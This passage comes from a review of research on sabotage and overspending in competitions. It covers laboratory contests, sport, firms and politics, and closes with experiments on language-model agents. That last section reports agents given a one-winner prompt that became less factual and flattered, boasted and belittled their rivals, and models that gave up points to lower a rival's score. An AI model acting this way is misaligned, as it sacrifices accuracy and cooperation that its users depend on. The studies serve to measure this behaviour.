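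| Fixed individual standards | None on measured work, but no reason to help | Does not pay | Each agent's own work and a suitable standard | May not match output | Agents can pass off each other's work as their own |

The budget matters less when the reward is a training signal. Groves remarked that his payments could be "success indicators" instead of money, in which case their sum would not have to equal any particular fraction of output. A designer can therefore reward every agent with the full joint result without spending more, which avoids the problem in Holmstrom's theorem. Difference rewards and Shapley values reduce the noise that remains in this reward, but they can reward sabotage unless the baseline excludes damage the agent itself caused.

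## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers test these predictions in two ways. In a chosen-effort experiment, participants pick a number for effort, and sometimes another for sabotage, from a list that shows what each number costs. The experimenter sets the costs and so can calculate the exact equilibrium, but picking a number isn't tiring or boring as real work can be. In a real-effort experiment, participants do a task such as stuffing envelopes, and can spoil or misreport each other's work. This is closer to a job, but researchers can't observe how hard each person finds the task. They can therefore compare behavior under different reward rules, but can't test it against an exact prediction.

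### Overspending in contests without sabotage

Most contest experiments use Tullock's raffle. Millner and Pratt ran the first one in 1989, pairing participants to compete for an $8 prize and changing the pairs from round to round. In equilibrium each person spends $2, but the participants spent significantly more on average, and the amounts varied widely even though everyone had the same incentives.

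*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such experiments. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%. At that rate, two people competing for a prize of 100 spend a total of 86 instead of the equilibrium 50. In several experiments the average participant lost money on the contest, although in theory no agent would accept an average loss.

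Larger groups overspend by more. Lim and colleagues found that spending exceeded the equilibrium amount by 30% in pairs, 61% in groups of four and 230% in groups of nine. Equilibrium spending in these groups is 50%, 75% and 89% of the prize, which implies that they actually spent about 65%, 121% and 293% of it. Total spending rises with the number of contestants much faster than the theory predicts.

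People also overspend in all-pay auctions, but in rank-order tournaments, experimenters since Bull and colleagues in 1987 have usually found average effort close to the theoretical prediction.

### Why people spend too much

Mistakes explain part of the excess. Someone who doesn't understand the rules and picks an amount at random will spend half of the budget on average, so a larger budget should lead to more overspending. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium amount is 22.5. With a budget of 60, participants spent 29.3 on average, close to the 30 that random choice would produce. With a budget of 40, they spent 21.0, which is close to the random average of 20 and slightly less than the equilibrium amount.

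Sheremeta also uses mistakes to explain why two of the 30 experiments found no significant overspending, since both gave participants small budgets. This explanation fits one experiment better than the other. In one, people could spend at most 20 on a prize of 72, so random choices would average only 10. In the other, they could spend up to 24 on a prize of 32, so random choices would average 12. That should still have produced overspending, because equilibrium spending in a raffle for 32 is never more than 8.

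A larger budget also makes people richer, which may lead them to spend more freely. Baik and colleagues found that spending rises with the budget and then falls, which they attribute to wealth. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2017), a comment on Sheremeta's survey of the same name, reanalyses the survey's data with a different statistical model and finds support for both explanations.

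When two people compete for a prize of 100, spending more than the equilibrium amount of 25 is never worthwhile, whatever the rival spends, so wrong guesses about the rival cannot explain overspending. In an experiment by Fonseca, participants who saw their rival's choice before making their own still overspent. In larger groups, people who underestimate their rivals' spending do have a reason to spend more than the equilibrium amount.

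Mistakes may persist because they cost little. In a four-person raffle for a prize of 100, each person spends 18.75 in equilibrium and makes an average profit of 6.25. Someone who doubles their spending while the others keep to 18.75 still makes an average profit of 2.5. A participant who wins either 100 or nothing in each round will hardly notice the difference.

People may also enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of the four-person contest, Sheremeta asked participants how much they would spend to win a prize worth nothing. More than 40% spent something, and those who did tended to spend more on the real prize, although the correlation was modest (0.31). Some may have spent money only because the experimenter asked for a number, or because they were still confused.

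In the theory, enjoyment of winning works like a larger prize. To raise spending from 22.5 to 29.3, winning would have to feel as good as adding 36 to the prize of 120. But the same enjoyment should have raised spending to 29.3 with the smaller budget too, and it didn't. Enjoyment of winning also doesn't explain why the excess grows with group size, unless beating eight rivals is several times as enjoyable as beating one.

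People who care about relative standing have a further reason to compete, because they value a rival's loss in itself. Mago and colleagues found that 67% of their participants behaved as status-seekers, and 51% showed some enjoyment of winning. Balafoutas and colleagues measured people's attitudes to others' earnings with a separate set of choices, rather than inferring them from behaviour in the contest. They found that spiteful participants and those who disliked inequality competed harder.

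Attitudes to risk help explain why some people spend more than others, but not why people overspend on average. Those who dislike risk or losses generally spend less, but in an experiment by Kong, participants overspent at every level of loss aversion. The common tendency to overrate small chances and underrate large ones doesn't explain overspending in two-person contests either. A standard estimate of that tendency implies that each contestant would spend about 13 on a prize of 100, less than the 25 predicted without it.

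Contestants overspend less when they share the prize. Chowdhury and colleagues either raffled the prize or divided it in proportion to spending, with the same equilibrium in both cases. Under proportional sharing, people spent amounts closer to the equilibrium and differed less from each other. Sheremeta notes that sharing removes the enjoyment of winning. It also gives people clearer feedback, because they see in each round what their spending earned. An organiser who has to distribute a fixed sum may therefore reduce waste by sharing it instead of raffling it.

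Other changes reduce overspending. People spend less when they earned their budget than when the experimenter gave it to them, and less when they receive it in small amounts each round. Showing contestants photographs of each other also reduces spending. In an experiment by Cason and colleagues, contestants who could talk to each other agreed to spend almost nothing. Such an agreement is good for everyone when effort produces nothing useful, but an employer who wanted the effort would see it as collusion.

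### How sabotage responds to the prize gap

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, separated the effect of the prize gap from that of total pay. They divided 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of four, with one member acting as the employer and three as workers. Each group played 30 rounds. The employer set total pay at 300 or 600 points and chose one of five prize gaps, from 0 to 192. Each worker then picked an effort between 0 and 100 and, in most groups, an amount of sabotage between 0 and 50, which the computer subtracted from both rivals' output. The basic version used neutral words, so workers chose "number A" and "number B".

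Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, but by less than the theory predicts. When the gap widened by 100, effort rose by 11 instead of the predicted 29, sabotage by 4 instead of 8, and output by 3 instead of 12.5. Sabotage came closer to its predicted response than effort did.

The averages per worker were as follows. The last three rows cover all pay schemes that employers chose.

| Version and pay | Effort | Sabotage of each rival | Output |
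|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, fixed wages | 24.9 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| Neutral words, tournaments | 37.9 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Neutral words, all schemes | 34.3 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| Workplace words, including "sabotage" | 35.0 | 7.1 | 20.8 |
| Group chat | 43.6 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

When the experiment was described in neutral words, each worker exerted 13 more units of effort under tournaments than under fixed wages, but additional sabotage destroyed more than 10 of them. The extra output was worth about 7 points to the employer, while each worker's costs rose by about 16 points, calculated at the average choices. Employers chose the pay schemes themselves, so some of the difference may be due to the particular groups in which they chose tournaments.

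Doubling total pay raised effort by about 9 but left sabotage unchanged. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that the workers wanted to repay a generous employer. They could do so by working harder, which also improved their chances of winning, whereas giving up sabotage would have reduced those chances. Raising everyone's pay therefore seems to be a poor way to reduce sabotage.

Organisers learn to avoid large prizes when sabotage is possible. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, employers chose tournaments in 59% of rounds when workers could sabotage and about 85% when they could not. Harbring and Irlenbusch report a similar result from Falk, Fehr and Huffman, who let each of two workers either leave the rival alone or destroy all the rival's output. Workers destroyed output less often when the prize gap was small, and organisers responded by offering smaller gaps than they did when sabotage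 was impossible. This supports Lazear's explanation of why firms compress pay. But because workers could only destroy everything or nothing, the experiment did not test whether people would commit minor sabotage at small gaps.

*How many winners are good to have?* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which changing the number of contestants had almost no effect on behaviour. This is consistent with the theory, because each act of sabotage harmed all rivals at once. The proportion of winners mattered more, and workers were more productive when the numbers of winner and loser prizes were balanced.

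### Output that nobody produces

The computer in these experiments subtracts sabotage from output, but sabotage can also reduce output by discouraging work. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, measured this effect in a real-effort experiment. They asked 160 American students, in groups of eight, to prepare letters and address the envelopes by hand for 30 minutes. Afterwards, everyone counted the envelopes in each box and rated their quality. A US Postal Service letter carrier did the same, which gave the researchers an independent measure.

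Students on a piece rate earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments they earned the same rate, and the best worker also received a $25 bonus. In one version, only the supervisor's count and rating affected pay. In the other, co-workers' reports counted too, so students could improve their chances of winning the bonus by understating what others had done.

| Reward rule | Envelopes made | Adjusted by the letter carrier | Adjusted by co-workers |
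|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, co-workers' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus made students work harder only when their co-workers had no influence over it. When co-workers' reports counted toward the bonus, students produced less than on a piece rate. Misreporting by itself only moves pay from one person to another. The loss came from students making 2.5 fewer envelopes each, and from lower quality.

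Carpenter and colleagues attribute this loss to expected sabotage. Only 60% of students expected an accurate count when co-workers' reports affected the bonus, compared with 89% across the whole experiment. Those who expected an accurate count produced 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes than the others. The harmful effect of the reports disappears once the analysis accounts for these expectations. However, students described their expectations only after the task, so some may have justified working little by saying they had expected unfair treatment.

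Students paid a piece rate could misreport each other's work just as easily but gained nothing by it. Their ratings were, if anything, slightly generous, and letting those ratings affect pay made no significant difference. This directly supports the prediction that paying for individual output removes the motive for sabotage.

The tournament was expensive even without sabotage. The $25 bonus led each group to produce about 9 more quality-adjusted envelopes, and the organiser also paid the usual $1 for each of them. The bonus was therefore worth paying only if a finished envelope was worth more than about $3.67.

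### Sabotage for rank alone

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) studied competition with no money at stake. They paid 585 students in Rennes and Lyon a flat one euro per round to decode numbers into letters. Students worked in groups of three that changed every round, and could read magazines instead of working. In some sessions, each student saw the group's ranking at the end of the round, and later partners could see how often each student had come first or last.

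Seeing how they ranked raised students' average score from 23.2 to 28.8. Charness and colleagues then let students pay five cents per point to lower others' scores. Only 7% did so in a given round, but 35% did so at least once in ten rounds. When the screen showed a gold medal for the best student and a donkey hat for the worst, 14% sabotaged someone in a given round and 51% did so at least once. Saboteurs typically gave up a fifth or more of their pay for the round.

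The average score fell from 28.8 to 25.1 when sabotage was possible. Sabotage itself removed only 0.4 points. Students decoding less accounted for the other 3.3 points, nearly nine tenths of the loss. The share of scores that were zero because a student had done no work rose from under 1% to 8%, as high as when students saw no ranking. Students also worked less in the round after they were sabotaged.

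Other students could buy extra points for themselves, which is cheating without sabotage. They did this more often, in 15% of cases, but it hardly affected how much anyone decoded. A false score moves a colleague down the ranking but doesn't destroy their work, which may be why it was less discouraging.

Charness and colleagues think the saboteurs were not simply spiteful, because students mostly attacked the person just above them or someone with the same score. A spiteful student would have attacked others regardless of rank. Competition itself may make people less generous, though. When the supervisor alone decided the bonus in Carpenter's tournament, students still credited each other with nearly one envelope too few, although this result has borderline statistical significance.

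### Attacks on leaders and hidden standings

According to the theory, saboteurs should attack whoever stands between them and the prize. The results of both real-effort experiments fit this. In the tournament where co-workers' reports counted, Carpenter's students systematically undercounted the envelopes only of those who had made more than they had. If someone was four envelopes ahead of them, they typically reported a lead of three. They were less restrained about quality, which is harder to check, and underrated even people who had made the same number of envelopes. In the decoding experiment, the student in third place attacked the student in second place rather than the leader. That makes sense when each place carries some status, whereas with a single prize the leader would be the better target.

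*Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) reports experimental evidence for hiding interim results to protect early leaders from sabotage.

In another version of the sabotage experiment, Charness and colleagues found that blurring rivals' scores did not reduce sabotage. Students saw their own score exactly but saw each rival's score with a random error of up to two points. In a given round, 18% sabotaged others, compared with 14% when they saw exact scores, and the difference was not significant after allowing for other factors. Uncertainty may have put some students off sabotage, while others may have bought extra to be safe. Average scores were above 20, so an error of up to two points would often have left the ranking clear.

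### Retaliation, visibility and language

People sabotage more when they expect others to do the same. Students in Carpenter's experiment undercounted their co-workers' envelopes less when they expected their own to be counted accurately. In another real-effort experiment, *Gender Differences in Sabotage*, men and women performed equally well but differed strongly in how much they sabotaged. The difference came from their beliefs about how much their opponent would sabotage, and it vanished when they received even an imprecise signal about the opponent's sabotage. In groups where sabotage is rare, publishing reliable figures on how often it happens might therefore reduce it.

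Victims in the decoding experiment sabotaged more after an attack, even though they never learned who had attacked them and had new partners in the next round. Charness and colleagues call this blind revenge.

Revealing who committed sabotage could deter it or provoke more of it. Charness and colleagues cite an experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh in which two players could destroy each other's money for no gain. Up to 40% of players were willing to do so, especially when they could hide it. Charness and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bolle and colleagues in which players who could take revenge often started vendettas, even though they began with equal amounts and had nothing to gain.

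The experimenter's wording also matters. When Harbring and Irlenbusch called the players employers and employees and the destructive choice "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 overall, and from 5.7 to 2.3 under fixed wages. The overall difference is only weakly significant in a direct comparison, since just 12 groups saw the workplace wording.

Group chat had a larger effect, cutting sabotage by more than half and more than doubling output. Players used the chat to agree on high fixed wages in return for hard work, and employers chose fixed wages in 60% of rounds instead of 29%. The employer could read every message, so workers had difficulty colluding at the employer's expense. The benefits disappeared in the last round, when players had no future cooperation to lose.

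The students in the decoding experiment sabotaged schoolmates less than strangers, but they bought more points for themselves when the whole group came from one school.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in most of these experiments were small. The largest prize gap in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment was worth just under one euro per round, and the average saboteur in the decoding experiment without medals spent 20 cents. Charness and colleagues argue that if people sabotage each other over so little, they will do so more when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but sabotage is also riskier outside the laboratory, where a saboteur can lose a job. Nobody in the decoding experiment faced any penalty. The stakes were larger in the envelope experiment, where the $25 bonus was about twice what a student earned from piecework in half an hour.

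In a chosen-effort experiment, participants also see a box for sabotage next to the box for effort, and may enter a number simply because the box is there. Workers on fixed wages had nothing to gain from sabotage, so the sabotage among them suggests that some participants did this. In a workplace, a saboteur has to think of the idea, find an opportunity and hide the evidence. Carpenter's students at least had to misreport what they had seen, but they too had instructions to judge their rivals. The experiments therefore provide better evidence about how sabotage changes with the reward rule than about how common it is.

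Participants interacted briefly and anonymously. They could not build a reputation over years or leave for another employer. The experiments therefore did not test the prediction that able people will avoid contests with heavy sabotage. The nearest equivalent to such avoidance is the rise in the number of students in the decoding experiment who did no work.

We also learn little about shared credit from these experiments. Those with sabotage used fixed prizes, rankings or individual pay, and the experiment by Freeman and colleagues on equal sharing did not include sabotage. None of them tests whether teammates become rivals once the relative weight α exceeds the output elasticity β. To test this, an experimenter would have to let partners damage each other's contributions to a joint product, and vary both how the partners divide its value and how fast that value grows with their work.

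## Records from sport, firms and other real competitions

Sabotage is hard to study outside the laboratory, partly because saboteurs hide it. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, point out that employers don't like to admit that it happens, that a drop in output may have other causes, such as a broken machine, and that firms rarely change their rewards in a way that allows a clean comparison. Most of the field evidence therefore comes from sport.

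Referees miss some fouls, so these studies have to assume that unpunished fouls rise and fall with punished ones. The record can also leave out the player who committed the sabotage. In the 2006 World Cup final, Marco Materazzi of Italy provoked Zinedine Zidane of France, who struck him and received a red card. Del Corral and his co-authors count this as successful sabotage by Italy, because France had to finish the match with ten men, but the referee's report shows only Zidane's offence.

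### Three points for a win

In 1995 the Spanish football league began to award three points for a win instead of two. A draw still earned one point and a defeat none. The change was meant to encourage more attacking play, but it also gave teams more reason to protect a lead. A team that let a one-goal lead slip into a draw now lost two points instead of one. For a team one goal behind, an equaliser was still worth one point.

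Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, compared the 1994/95 season with 1998/99. To allow for general changes in playing style, they subtracted the changes in the same teams' behaviour in another competition, whose rewards had stayed the same. Teams made more attempts on goal and won more corner kicks, but they also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. The league had wanted more goals, but the total number did not change. Attendance suffered, and teams that fouled more drew smaller crowds to their rivals' grounds.

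Del Corral and colleagues object to the choice of seasons because in 1998 football's world governing body made a tackle from behind a sending-off offence, which could have changed the number of cards for reasons unrelated to points. The tackling rule presumably applied in the comparison competition too, which weakens the objection. Their study uses the seasons immediately before and after the change in points, when no other rules changed and most players stayed the same. But it has no comparison competition, so its result could reflect an ordinary difference between one year and the next.

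They counted red cards, which are rarer than yellow cards and cost a team much more.

| Team's position when it received the card | Red cards per match, 1994/95 | Red cards per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Red cards for winning teams rose from about 27 in the first season to about 60 in the second. These numbers are small, but a rise of that size is unlikely to be pure chance. After allowing for the score, the time left, the teams and the referee, del Corral and colleagues still found an increase for winning teams and a decrease for losing teams. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

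The increase in red cards came from the teams that now had more to lose by conceding a goal, which fits Lazear's theory. If players had simply tried harder, losing teams should have received more red cards too. Some of the increase may still come from honest defending, because a team protecting a lead makes more tackles and mistimes some of them.

Del Corral and colleagues cite studies of other countries that also found more defensive play. In Germany, winning teams became more cautious and both sides took fewer shots. In Portugal, favourites scored more after the change, but underdogs defended more and scored less. In England, which introduced three points for a win in 1981, the average number of goals did not change.

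### A free foul in judo

While the three-point rule raised the reward for winning, a rule change in judo reduced the penalty for sabotage. Judo referees give a minor penalty to fighters who, for example, bend back an opponent's finger to break a grip or adopt an excessively defensive posture. Until 2009, the first such penalty gave the opponent the lowest of the sport's four scores. The judo federation then abolished that score, so the first penalty became a warning that gave the opponent no score. A second penalty still gave the opponent the next score up, and a fighter who received a fourth still lost the fight.

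Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, compared the fights at the last world championships under the old rule with those at the first under the new one, 1,422 fights in all.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with one penalty | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
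| Average time to a fighter's first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |
| Fights won outright by a throw or hold | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Scores for throws and holds per fight, without the abolished score | 1.31 | 1.21 |

The average number of penalties per fighter more than doubled, from 0.46 to 0.99. Penalties had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the increase did not continue an earlier trend. The 2009 championships also gave fewer defeated fighters a second chance, but applying that rule to the 2007 fights did not change the results.

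The increase in second and third penalties is harder to explain, because the new rule did not reduce the punishment for them. If anything, a second penalty now added more punishment than before, since the first carried none. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter suggest that fighters used the free penalty the first time they were in trouble, which left them more time to collect others. Stricter refereeing could produce the same pattern. Referees may give a warning more readily when it has no immediate consequences, and the fighter is then only one offence away from a real penalty. The records do not distinguish between these explanations, so part of the increase may not reflect any change in how people fought.

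Not every penalty is a clear case of sabotage. Referees punish fighters for bending an opponent's finger, which is clearly sabotage, but also for not attacking, which is closer to refusing to compete.

The researchers surveyed 115 people at a tournament in Amsterdam to judge the effect on spectators. Those who knew the rules strongly disliked penalties and preferred fights that end with an outright win. The damage was modest by that standard. Scores for throws and holds fell by about 8%, but outright wins were as common as before.

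### What happens when referees punish more

If players foul more when fouls go unpunished, harsher penalties and closer monitoring should reduce fouls. The evidence from sport is mixed. When the tackle from behind became a sending-off offence in English football, yellow cards increased but red cards did not. Del Corral and colleagues interpret this as a sign that players replaced one kind of illegal play with another.

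When North American ice hockey added a second referee to a random subset of games, the number of recorded fouls did not fall. Players may still have fouled less, since two referees see more than one and could have caught a larger share of the fouls. In American college basketball, McCormick and Tollison found that the number of fouls called fell by more than 30% after games went from two referees to three in 1978. The number of fouls committed probably fell by even more, since an extra referee should notice more of them.

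### Close races

In theory, effort and sabotage are both more worthwhile when competitors are closely matched, so organisers who even out a contest to encourage effort may also encourage sabotage. About 60% of British horse races are handicaps, in which better horses carry more weight. The favourite wins 28% of handicaps, compared with 41% of other races.

Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, studied 19,635 British horse races from 2011 and 2012. They counted as sabotage any interference for which the stewards found a jockey at fault, such as bumping a rival or forcing it off its line. Stewards found the jockey at fault for 0.68% of runners in handicaps and 0.46% in other races. The odds of interference were 57% higher in handicaps after adjusting for differences such as race distance and prize money. The same jockeys also offended more often in handicaps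 than in other races, so who rides in them does not fully explain the difference.

Races that the betting market expected to be close had more interference, whether or not they were handicaps. But when Brown and Chowdhury allowed for closeness, the estimated effect of handicapping fell by only about a quarter. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out that stewards watch handicaps more carefully.

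It is also unclear how much of this interference was deliberate. In the typical case they quote, a jockey let a horse drift to the right, and the stewards suspended the jockey for two days for careless riding. Careless riding does more harm when horses run close together, as they do in an even race. But crowding probably doesn't fully explain the extra interference in handicaps, because interference that the stewards judged accidental was only slightly more common in those races.

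Jockeys who interfered finished 1.43 places higher on average than the betting odds predicted, and their victims did worse than predicted. Brown and Chowdhury treat this as the gain from sabotage. But part of the effect may arise because a horse that is running unusually well has more rivals to pass and so more chances to get in their way. The penalties still allow jockeys to gain from interfering. Stewards usually suspend the jockey from later meetings and rarely change the finishing order, partly because nobody can know where the horses would have finished otherwise.

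The study did not measure how hard the horses and jockeys tried, so it cannot show whether handicaps produced better racing overall. Fewer than one runner in a hundred was at fault, so the extra interference would have to be very damaging to outweigh even a small increase in effort across all runners.

### Favourites and underdogs

Theory predicts that able contestants attract the most sabotage, and judo data support this. Fighters received more penalties when their opponent had a higher world ranking, and highly ranked fighters received slightly fewer themselves. But because a judo fighter has only one opponent, the result does not test whom fighters would sabotage if they had a choice. Strong opponents also attack more often, which creates more occasions for an illegal block.

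*Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, 2013) studies sabotage in football. Its model predicts that favourites put in more productive effort, while underdogs are more tempted to sabotage. One reason to expect this is that a favourite loses more from a sending-off, since it would probably have won by playing fairly.

In British racing, however, the jockeys who interfered with rivals mostly rode horses with a good chance of winning. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European football, found that favourites who were losing badly increased their unsporting behaviour more than losing underdogs did. The difference between judo and racing may come from the number of rivals. An underdog in judo needs to stop only one person, whereas a jockey on a slow horse would gain little from bumping one of many faster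 ones. Competitors seem more likely to foul when it could change the result, which fits the football study's finding that yellow cards were most common when one goal separated the teams.

### Prize gaps and dangerous driving

Competitors can also harm each other through recklessness, without targeting anyone. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, looked for this in 28 American stock-car races in 1990. They measured the prize gap as the difference between the average prize for the top 20 drivers and the average for the rest. This gap ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000.

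Below the average prize gap of $11,400, each additional $1,000 improved a driver's result by almost five places on a scale that combined finishing position with the speed of the race. Above the average, a larger gap made no measurable difference. Because only one driver can finish in each position, all the drivers can improve on this scale only if the race is faster. Some of the effect may therefore reflect faster tracks that also paid larger prizes, although the analysis allowed for track length. A second series, which measured how far each team drove in a fixed time, also showed higher speeds with larger gaps.

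Becker and Huselid measured danger by counting the laps that drivers had to complete at reduced speed while crews cleared the track, usually about 38 per race. Across all the races, this number was unrelated to the prize gap. Larger prizes were associated with fewer slow laps at ordinary gaps, but at very large gaps each additional $1,000 was associated with 4.5 more.

This would mean that the largest prizes made racing more dangerous without making it faster, but the evidence is thin. All but three of the races had gaps between $8,000 and $13,000, so the finding about very large gaps depends on three races at most. It also weakened considerably when the researchers included the Daytona race, which had the largest prizes. Crashes may not be a loss to the organiser, since Becker and Huselid note that the excitement they create attracts fans.

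### Ranking employees

Researchers can measure fouls in sport, but sport differs from most workplaces because a football league wants its teams to be rivals, while a firm usually needs the people it ranks to work together. Becker and Huselid also point out that tournament theory is hard to test in firms. Firms have most reason to rank people when individual output is hard to measure, but researchers need to measure output to find out whether ranking works.

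Firms also choose their own reward rules. When researchers raised the idea of tournament incentives with a stock-car racing official, the official replied, "Of course, that's why we do it!" If firms adopt ranking where they expect it to help, comparing them with other firms will not show what ranking would do elsewhere.

This limits what we can conclude from the Australian survey by Drago and Garvey. Competition for rewards may have discouraged employees from helping each other, but the lack of cooperation may also have come first, because firms whose employees work mostly alone lose less by ranking them. The survey also cannot show whether employees' own extra work made up for the help they withheld.

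The best-known case is Microsoft, which rated employees relative to their colleagues under its former chief executive Steve Ballmer. Top-rated employees received bonuses and promotions, and those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite press reports that partly blame this system for the company's decline after 2000. They also cite an engineer who described open sabotage between colleagues.

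The engineer's account is useful evidence of what ranking can lead people to do, but it does not show how common sabotage was or how much harm it did. The company's fortunes also have other explanations. Microsoft's share price had peaked during the internet bubble, which burst in 2000. The company was also fighting an antitrust case at the time, and it later fell behind in web search and smartphones. The word "decline" can itself mislead, because Microsoft's annual revenue more than tripled between 2000 and 2013.

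Microsoft's later recovery does not show whether the ranking system had harmed the company either. Microsoft dropped the system in late 2013, but it appointed a new chief executive a few months later and turned increasingly to cloud computing. A better test would compare departments that stopped ranking at different times, using records of how often employees reviewed each other's work, answered questions or introduced faults into shared code.

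### Rival firms and politicians

Firms that compete for customers can be more open about harming each other. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen in the 1890s to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders, so that Patterson could sell to those customers later. This is an unusually clear case of sabotage, since the men he employed sold nothing themselves and did nothing to promote his machines.

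Advertising that attacks a rival is harder to judge. The soup maker Progresso ran advertisements pointing out that its competitor Campbell's sold 95 soups containing the flavour enhancer MSG, and Campbell's soup sales in the United States reportedly fell by 4% to 5%. The advertisements harmed a rival, but they also gave customers accurate information. Customers benefited only if they had a good reason to avoid MSG, which American food regulators consider safe.

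Political attacks can lack even that justification. Before the British election of 1997, the Conservative Party ran an advertisement showing the Labour leader Tony Blair with demonic eyes, which gave voters no information about Labour's policies. Labour won by a landslide, but nobody knows how people would have voted without the advertisement.

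## Experiments with language-model agents in competition

Harbring and Irlenbusch had to pay their participants to make them compete, but researchers can make language-model agents compete more cheaply. Some state in the prompt, the text an agent reads before it starts, that only one agent can win. Others give the agents tasks that cannot all be completed, or select agents by repeatedly copying those that earn the most and discarding the rest. Announcing a prize only tests how agents respond to the description of a reward, whereas selection and training attach real consequences to winning.

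### One announced winner

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary debates between models with debates that only one model could win. In the basic version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 worked on the same task. In each round, all four read everything written so far and submitted new proposals at the same time. The competitive prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, whose proposal an evaluator would adopt. The loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform. The prompt still made the task the agent's first priority.

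The tasks were difficult search questions with one right answer, research proposals, and short persuasive essays on social issues. Another language model rated each contribution for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and belittling of others. The over-competition score is the average of these four ratings. In some debates, a language model acting as a "fair judge" scored the proposals after each round and pointed out their weaknesses.

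| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner, with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Search questions: correct answers | 24% | 20% | 10% |

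A text's factuality is the average score of its claims when checked against web searches, where a false claim scores 0, a partly true one 0.5 and a true one 1. Factuality fell by about half in the persuasive essays and by more in the research proposals. Hostility and the loss of accuracy were both much smaller on the search questions, which gave agents less opportunity to show off.

Only part of the over-competition score resembles sabotage. In the persuasive essays, boasting rose from 0.50 to 1.80 and inflammatory language from 0.24 to 1.62. Belittling, the only one of the score's four components that targets a rival, rose from 0.14 to 1.17, just over a quarter of the total increase. Agents could not change a rival's text, so they could only make the rival look worse. The prompt mostly produced effort that serves only to win, like the polished demonstrations in the software example.

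Ma and colleagues also ran the competitive debates with ten models instead of four. Belittling was lower on every task, falling from 1.17 to 0.96 in the persuasive essays and from 1.59 to 0.90 in the research proposals. The theory of sabotage predicts a drop in larger groups, but several of the six added models were among the least competitive in the study, which could explain the difference just as well.

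The fair judge reduced over-competition on every task and restored some of the lost factuality. But on the search questions, the share of correct answers fell to 10%, half the share without the judge. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents agree too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. The judge also scored answers for clarity and confidence, which wrong answers can have too.

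A biased judge, who always praised the same agent, drew a great deal of flattery, much like the superior who decides a promotion in Chowdhury and Gürtler's example. In another version, the agents voted each round to eliminate whoever had made the worst proposal. Over-competition in the persuasive essays then fell to about the same level as with the fair judge, but some of the hostility moved into the votes. Ratings for scapegoating (criticising a rival in order to survive) rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third. This comes closest to sabotage, because a vote could remove a rival, and it resembles the way students undercounted each other's envelopes. Ma and colleagues still believe that the votes mostly reflected quality, since the agents that survived longest also rank highest on a public leaderboard.

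### Giving up points to lower a rival's

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, let models reduce a rival's score directly. Each of eight models chose among four ways of allocating points to itself and another model. In one version, option A gave 5 points to the model and 7 to its peer, while option B gave them 4 and 2. Choosing B instead of A lowered the model's score by one point and its peer's by five, turning a deficit of two into a lead of two. The researchers then told the model whether it was ahead or behind, and later which option the peer had supposedly picked, and let it change its choice each time.

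Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time in this version. When the stakes rose, Llama 4 Maverick accepted losses to impose larger ones on its peer. In one conversation, a Qwen model saw an aggressive move and then gave up four points to lower its peer's score.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe such choices as envy-like, but their labels depend partly on the models' stated reasons. Mistral Small also reliably chose B, and the researchers call it cooperative because its stated reason was fairness, while they treat the same choice by Claude as seeking advantage. B is hard to describe as cooperative in either case, because it gave the two models only 6 points in total and A would have given them 12.

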